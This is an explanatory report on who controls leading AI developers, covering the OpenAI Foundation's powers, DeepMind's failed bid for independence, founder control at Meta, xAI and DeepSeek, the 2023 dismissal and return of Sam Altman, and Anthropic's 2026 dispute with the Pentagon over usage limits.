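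The Foundation keeps its right to appoint every director as long as it owns one share of a special class, which gives it a majority of the votes for directors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation could fill each empty seat with its own choice the same day. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's stated public benefit and certain major transactions.

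OpenAI's directors have firmer instructions than Anthropic's on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors may balance safety against profit on every decision, but OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on these issues, not shareholders' financial interests, and shields them from liability for doing so. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, since many AI projects raise some safety question.

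The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair is not allowed to sit on the for-profit company's board.

The Foundation gave these undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its work. OpenAI had announced a plan in December 2024 that would have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control, but dropped it after talks with the two offices. Under the final terms, most directors of the for-profit company must be independent of management, and the attorneys general expect the Foundation to use its power to appoint and remove directors in line with the mission. They can apparently intervene if it doesn't.

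The OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members in late 2025, including Sam Altman, and it chooses its own successors. All of them except the safety committee's chair also sat on the for-profit company's board. To replace the company's board, the Foundation's directors would therefore have to remove themselves from it, so in practice one group of people holds the powers of both boards.

Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political weight to protect the public interest if the Foundation lets profit come first. Few others would have standing to sue. The terms may also change. In Fortune (2026), one expert predicted that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

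On paper, the Foundation's directors have about as much power as the nonprofit's directors had when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried and Reiter find little difference between the two arrangements apart from the profit cap and the new legal duties, which they don't expect to constrain anyone. They still think a repeat is unlikely in the near future. The new directors were presumably chosen partly because people expected them to behave differently, and stopping a project at OpenAI would achieve less now that rivals have caught up. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Foundation's rights may go untested for years.

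### Google DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, still runs it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. No trust or foundation has a say over either man's job. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, and both gave up their executive jobs in 2019.

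DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. *1843*, *The Economist*'s sister magazine, reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement under which a separate ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The founders then sought a broader arrangement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that their requests had included the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use, because they believed that no single company should control such powerful technology.

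Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. Two years later Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

Of the companies here, DeepMind is closest to the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. Its researchers know far more about their models than Alphabet's directors do, so they may well have a great deal of real authority over what to build and how to test it. But Alphabet can take that authority back. In the failed talks, DeepMind tried to turn it into a right that Alphabet could not revoke, and Alphabet used its formal power to refuse. Hassabis ended up with a bigger organisation but no more legal independence.

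### Where one person has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. He owns roughly an eighth of the company, but his shares carry ten votes each, so no director can stay on the board against his wishes and no shareholder proposal can pass without him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting for years the activist shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders may have been right early on, but they had no way to make Meta act.

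Musk's position is even stronger at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, because he could pass even a change that needed a two-thirds majority. xAI's history also shows that a public benefit commitment offers little protection when one person can cancel it. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. No foundation or attorney general had a say, whereas two attorneys general helped stop a much smaller retreat at OpenAI.

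When one person holds both formal and real authority, it is clear who is responsible for a release, and that person can't blame the board. A founder with this authority could delay a model for safety reasons without asking investors, but the delay would last only as long as the founder wanted. A director who objects to a release can argue, resign or go public, but cannot outvote the person who chose the board. Anthropic is a partial case. Its founders are as safe from shareholders as Zuckerberg is, but they have to agree among themselves, and the Trust's three directors do not owe their seats to the founders.

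DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly published models, grew out of a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Company records showed that Liang controlled about 84% of DeepSeek in 2024, though any later fundraising would lower that share. Chinese company law lets holders of two-thirds of the votes amend a company's articles of association, so he could change its internal rules alone. The state provides some outside control. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator is mainly concerned with what models tell users about politics and other sensitive subjects, so this check is a poor substitute for someone inside DeepSeek who could refuse to release a dangerous model.

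## Why was OpenAI's board unable to make its 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman stick?

Of the developers described so far, only OpenAI has had its board dismiss a chief executive who wanted to stay. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled the whole company. Its directors could dismiss anyone, investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and the outside directors owned no shares. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

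Much of the detail about the days in between comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman and others. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), Musk argued that they had abandoned a charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

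### How the directors came to act

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outside directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

Sutskever said under questioning in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several others left the board in quick succession. He had also talked about removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

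The outside directors also had complaints about Altman. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little. She said the board dismissed Altman for a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than for any one act. In a video deposition shown to the jury, McCauley described complaints from senior staff, lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

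One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his concerns. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it to the three outside directors by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the stories. Sutskever did not check them with the colleagues he named, and said it hadn't occurred to him. One story concerned the safety review of a new model. He testified that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported that review, but later realised he had not known. The directors therefore did better on the knowledge test than a board that hears only from its chief executive, but largely by relying on Murati, the chief technology officer,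 instead.

### From Friday to Tuesday

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. In the next day's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no example. Brockman lost the chair but was supposed to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

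Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but nobody on the board had warned it about the dismissal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury that a director should have called him first, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reports.

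The directors spent the weekend looking for someone to run the company. Sutskever recalled that on the Saturday or Sunday they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

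On Sunday Altman came to the company's headquarters to meet the board, while Murati worked to bring him back. The 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours suggest that she had used her new position to rehire him, with D'Angelo's knowledge. In one, Altman offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. The board publicly stood by it. Overnight the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

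On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned and brought the two men back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures out of about 700 staff. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day.

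Murati signed first. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part. Early that morning Murati had texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out that evening.

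Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was in the final stages of leading a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. According to The Information, it was back on track once Altman returned, with investors expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more.

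Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Altman and the new chair, the technology executive Bret Taylor, later set out the terms for staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

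### What the 2024 review found

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, and that the board's short public statement had described its reasons accurately. It found that the directors believed removing Altman would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. WilmerHale also found that the dismissal fell within the board's broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

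A board may replace a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in them, so few dismissals would meet the standard of "mandate". WilmerHale therefore found that the old directors had not exceeded their powers, but that nothing had required them to dismiss Altman. The summary leaves open whether the dismissal was sensible.

The main complaint about the review was that OpenAI kept the report private. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that the company had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. It was also awkward that the two directors overseeing the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge.

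WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor repeated this to reporters, calling it "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Later testimony complicates this account. Sutskever had written that Altman was creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and McCauley testified that the board doubted its oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Both accounts can be true if the directors were not worried about a particular product but could not rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. A board that may have to halt a release needs accurate information from the chief executive, so a breakdown in trust is also a safety problem.

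### What the court decided

The trial did not settle who had been right in 2023, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, and asked for $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The nine-person jury reached its finding on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the two claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim against Microsoft also failed, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

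The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. None of the claims concerned whether the directors should have dismissed Altman.

The testimony is still the best evidence available, although most of the witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, and Murati had founded a rival company. Taylor, who still chaired OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and had stepped aside from approving a deal with Reddit, in which Altman owns a stake. This testimony concerns the new board and has little bearing on how Altman treated the old one, and a chief executive might well be more careful with directors after an earlier board had dismissed him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust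 on trial* reports that Altman told the jury he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

### Could staff and Microsoft have reversed any dismissal?

The directors seem to have thought that removing Altman would do OpenAI little harm. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. By Monday evening, the company was likely to lose nearly all its employees if the board kept Altman out.

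On one view, any board that dismissed Altman would have faced the same threat from staff to leave, and the directors hadn't known this. On that view, the staff and Microsoft, which could employ them, had real authority over who ran OpenAI. Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's people, according to Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*, so staff would have had somewhere to go even without Microsoft.

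Microsoft's offer still mattered a great deal. Staff could move together and keep the same boss, which made their threat to leave much more credible. The offer also reduced what the directors could gain by holding out, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would not disappear if OpenAI imploded.

Suppose that replacing Altman would have benefited the nonprofit's mission by 10 and the directors expected the upheaval to harm it by 3. If nearly everyone left for Microsoft, the harm might rise to 12 and the benefit would shrink towards nothing, because Altman would be directing the same researchers in a company where the nonprofit had no say. Even directors who were still certain that he should go would then have had good reason to give in. This also weakens Toner's point about the mission. Letting OpenAI collapse might have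 served the mission if the work had stopped, but it would probably have continued at Microsoft.

The 747 signatures are limited evidence of what staff wanted, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and nobody had to carry out the threat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Murati had criticised Altman for a year or more and stood by those criticisms under oath. She backed his return because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Bensinger and Babu (2026) report. Sutskever gave much the same reason and called his reversal a "Hail Mary".

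The share sale must have mattered to some signatories, but it is hard to say how many. Their stock would sell for a high price only if the company kept its staff, so people would have signed whether they cared only about the money or only about the work. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

### How much did the handling matter?

The number of employees who had signed the letter threatening to leave grew from 505 to 747 in a day, which suggests that each signature made others more likely. An employee who expects everyone else to leave has little reason to stay, just as depositors rush to withdraw their money when they see others doing so. The first day or two therefore mattered a lot, and the directors handled them badly, so a better-prepared board might have succeeded.

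The directors gave little explanation to people who might have supported them. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" on what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, although she had supplied much of their evidence herself. Sutskever thought his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted legal advice that "wasn't very good".

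They also had no settled successor. Murati was the main source for the memo and the directors' choice to run the company, but she then became the first person to sign the letter against them. Toner testified that Murati wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had influenced it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati blamed the board's handling for "complete and utter chaos". Both criticisms may be fair, but the directors could have found out before they signed the decision whether she would defend it.

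The board's haste can reasonably be defended. Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and the majority for dismissal was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea. Without her, the board would have had five members, and the plan would have needed the votes of all three remaining supporters. Altman could easily have learned of a longer inquiry with interviews across the company.

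Secrecy explains only part of the board's failure. The directors could have prepared a longer statement with two or three examples, secured a successor willing to defend the decision, and called Nadella an hour before the announcement, all without telling Altman. Sutskever had not checked the stories, so publishing the examples would have been risky, another problem caused by the hurried preparation.

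Better handling would probably have reduced the damage, but perhaps not by enough. Brockman would most likely have resigned anyway. McCauley said the directors had heard that he and Altman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire OpenAI's staff. Unlike Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana, OpenAI's directors had no voters to appeal to. Without the support of staff or investors, they could have won only by waiting for the threat of resignations to fade, and they could not wait when almost everyone was threatening to leave. That threat explains why the board gave in, and the board's poor preparation helps explain why it spread so fast, even to people who had wanted Altman gone.

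### What the directors kept

The directors' formal authority still had some effect during those five days. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a legal way to remove a director, which is why the letter demanded that the directors resign. According to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026), Altman told the jury that he returned at the board's invitation. If the three remaining directors had refused to sign anything, Altman could have gone to Microsoft, but he could not have returned to OpenAI.

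The directors had some bargaining power. On the Sunday after the dismissal, D'Angelo was already trying to get them to agree on a new board, but Altman and Nadella rejected the proposed board. In the end, the old directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board, kept one of their own members on it and obtained an outside review.

The directors' opponents also had a say in who replaced them. Nadella acknowledged that he and his Microsoft colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned, and had vetoed at least two. One of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

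Within four months, the old directors had lost most of what they had won. After the review, Altman rejoined the board with three new members. The company adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which are useful but don't give anyone power over the chief executive. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. The nonprofit did keep its right to appoint the company's directors.

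## How do investors, suppliers, customers and staff influence decisions without votes?

OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had no votes on the board in November 2023, but together they made it impossible for the board to stand by its decision to fire Sam Altman. Few exit threats are that dramatic. More often, someone attaches a condition to something the company needs, such as money, computing power or a large contract, and the company changes course before anyone has to carry out a threat.

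Influence is not the same as control, and competition law distinguishes between them. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control the company. But influence can range from advice that a board can ignore to a threat that leaves it no real choice, so it helps to apply the knowledge, agenda and stopping tests to one decision at a time.

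### Investors who could ask for their money back

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The nonprofit still controlled the company and capped investors' profits. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* says that some investors had this right and could also renegotiate.

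Thrive Capital, which led the round, also got an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI met an undisclosed revenue goal. The goal gave OpenAI little reason to launch products earlier, because meeting it would let Thrive buy more shares at the old price.

In December 2024 OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The next large investment came with a firmer deadline for restructuring. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The first $10 billion arrived in April. The rest was due in December, but SoftBank could cut the total by half, to $20 billion, if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

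Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor whose work with Reiter compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, thinks nobody really chose the structure OpenAI ended up with. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that, after the original choice of a nonprofit, the company "was constrained in how it could evolve in response to the need for funds". He called the result the best that could have been done under those constraints.

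### How two attorneys general outweighed the investors

State attorneys general in the United States supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. The company said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and with the offices of Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California.

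The reversal was only partial, because OpenAI still planned to replace capped profits with ordinary shares. Investors wanted this change, which would also make a stock market listing possible. They had asked for a normal financial stake more than for control of the board, so OpenAI could satisfy the attorneys general without losing SoftBank.

The investors' deadline probably helped the attorneys general. If one of them had sued and the case had taken a year, OpenAI might have had an 80% chance of winning, but a win in the middle of 2026 would still have come after the December deadline. Even a weak case would therefore have been enough if it took long enough, so OpenAI had good reason to settle with them first. An investor's deadline also gives bargaining power to anyone else who can delay the company.

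SoftBank's own threat to walk away also became less believable during the year. In March it had agreed to invest at a $300 billion valuation of OpenAI, but a later sale of existing shares valued the company at $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On paper, shares that cost SoftBank $22.5 billion at the March price were then worth about $37.5 billion, so walking away meant giving up a gain of about $15 billion. SoftBank's board still approved the last $22.5 billion only on condition that OpenAI complete a restructuring aimed at an eventual listing, according to Verdict, which cites The Information. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October and that SoftBank paid on 26 December. TechInformed puts the whole round at $41 billion, including $11 billion from co-investors.

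OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, because existing contracts gave Microsoft a share of profits and rights to the technology. The two companies bargained for months. Microsoft's stake fell from 32% to 27.5%, according to SiliconANGLE. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. In return, it got rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and a very large order for its cloud services.

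David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk, whose side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra reports that he told the jury OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and the 2025 recapitalisation, without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. The lawyer also said the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The court never ruled on this, but if he was right, the nonprofit's directors did badly on the knowledge test, because they approved the terms without knowing what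 they were worth.

The investors did well on the agenda test because their conditions set the date and made it very expensive to remain a capped-profit company. The attorneys general did best on the stopping test. People with the legal right to object had more influence than the investors over who would control the company. None of the reported investment conditions concerned a particular model or safety test, so they are good evidence of investors' power over how OpenAI is organised but weak evidence of their power over what it releases.

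In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only customary closing conditions. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion to pay the second of three instalments on 1 July and planned to pay the third on 1 October, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Paying in stages gives an investor several chances to stop, but the investor may just need time to raise the money. Staged payments also give the investor much less leverage without a condition about how the company is run.

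### Cloud companies that own shares and sell rival models

AI developers need computing power both to train models and to answer users, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the few companies that can supply enough of it. They also own shares in the developers they supply, and they sell their own AI models. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, reported that the contracts behind three of these partnerships gave the cloud companies rights to be consulted and some control and exclusivity rights. The contracts also committed the developers to spending much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

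Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, but its rights to OpenAI's technology mattered as much as the computing it supplied. In 2025 OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool that competes with one of Microsoft's, for about $3 billion. According to Bloomberg, Windsurf did not want Microsoft to get its technology, and OpenAI could not persuade Microsoft to agree to an exception. The deal collapsed in July. Microsoft had no vote on the purchase and had not proposed it, so it does badly on the agenda test, but it passes the stopping test easily because it only had to leave an existing contract unchanged.

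A shortage of computing power can also delay a launch without anyone making a threat. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI had wanted to release its new GPT-4.5 model to both of its main groups of paying subscribers at once but had run out of graphics chips. Subscribers on the cheaper plan had to wait until the company added more chips the following week.

Developers can argue that they have no alternative to such deals because their work needs enormous amounts of computing power. When a lawyer put this to Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, at the Musk trial, she agreed that commercial AI products needed that computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". On her view, OpenAI became dependent because it chose a commercial strategy. Altman would presumably reply that a laboratory without leading models has little say in how the technology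 develops.

Anthropic depends on several suppliers, so each has much less hold over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI as its only supplier. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. According to court documents that *The New York Times* reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seats or board observers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in November 2025 it added Microsoft as a cloud supplier and investor. If one of these suppliers cut it off, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others, though probably not quickly, and the supplier would damage its own investment.

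Neither Amazon nor Google is publicly known to have used its position as a supplier to change an Anthropic release. They may lack the power to do so, or Anthropic may avoid plans they would dislike, which would leave no public trace. Google has the stronger motive to influence releases, because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The best-documented case of pressure from a customer began in July 2025, when the Department of Defense, which the current US administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all of its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District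 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events.

From December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made surveillance possible in ways that existing law did not anticipate. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

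On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. Congress created that designation to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

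Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic could have borne the loss of the contract, worth $200 million over two years, but it estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so on a literal reading Hegseth's order would have forced them to choose between the military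 and Anthropic. The Pentagon, as a customer, could therefore have cut off Anthropic's computing power as well as its income.

Anthropic kept its limits despite consequences it could foresee. By the stopping test, then, its leaders had real authority over the terms on which they sold Claude. Hegseth controlled the agenda by setting the date and the options, but he could not make Anthropic choose the option he preferred. The Pentagon still had real authority over whose AI the military would use, and it could get a similar model elsewhere. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

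The knowledge test is more complicated because Anthropic knew how its model behaved, while the department knew its operations. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it. It also could not see what military users typed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations, but the company had no technical means of enforcing its two written limits.

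### What each side had a right to do

Anthropic had a right to decline the new terms. The department was also entitled to buy from someone else, which Judge Rita Lin treated as undisputed in her ruling of 27 August 2026. The case was about the punishment that followed Anthropic's refusal.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism protected by the First Amendment and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth cited covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. Some of her strongest evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic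 Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost the other case. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the department's designation of the company under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions but held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build limits into Claude that blocked work the military considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did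 not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Part of the majority's concern would apply to any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed because it openly insisted on limits and might enforce them through the model's design. If the ruling stands, a developer that is open about its limits could be in a worse legal position with the Pentagon than one that has none.

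The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

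In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It cannot bar the rest of the government from using Claude or restrict contractors' other business. It can therefore lawfully do much less than Hegseth threatened in February, but still more than cancel one contract. Developers considering a similar refusal now have a better idea of the consequences, and some would probably decide not to refuse.

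### Staff who resign and staff who protest

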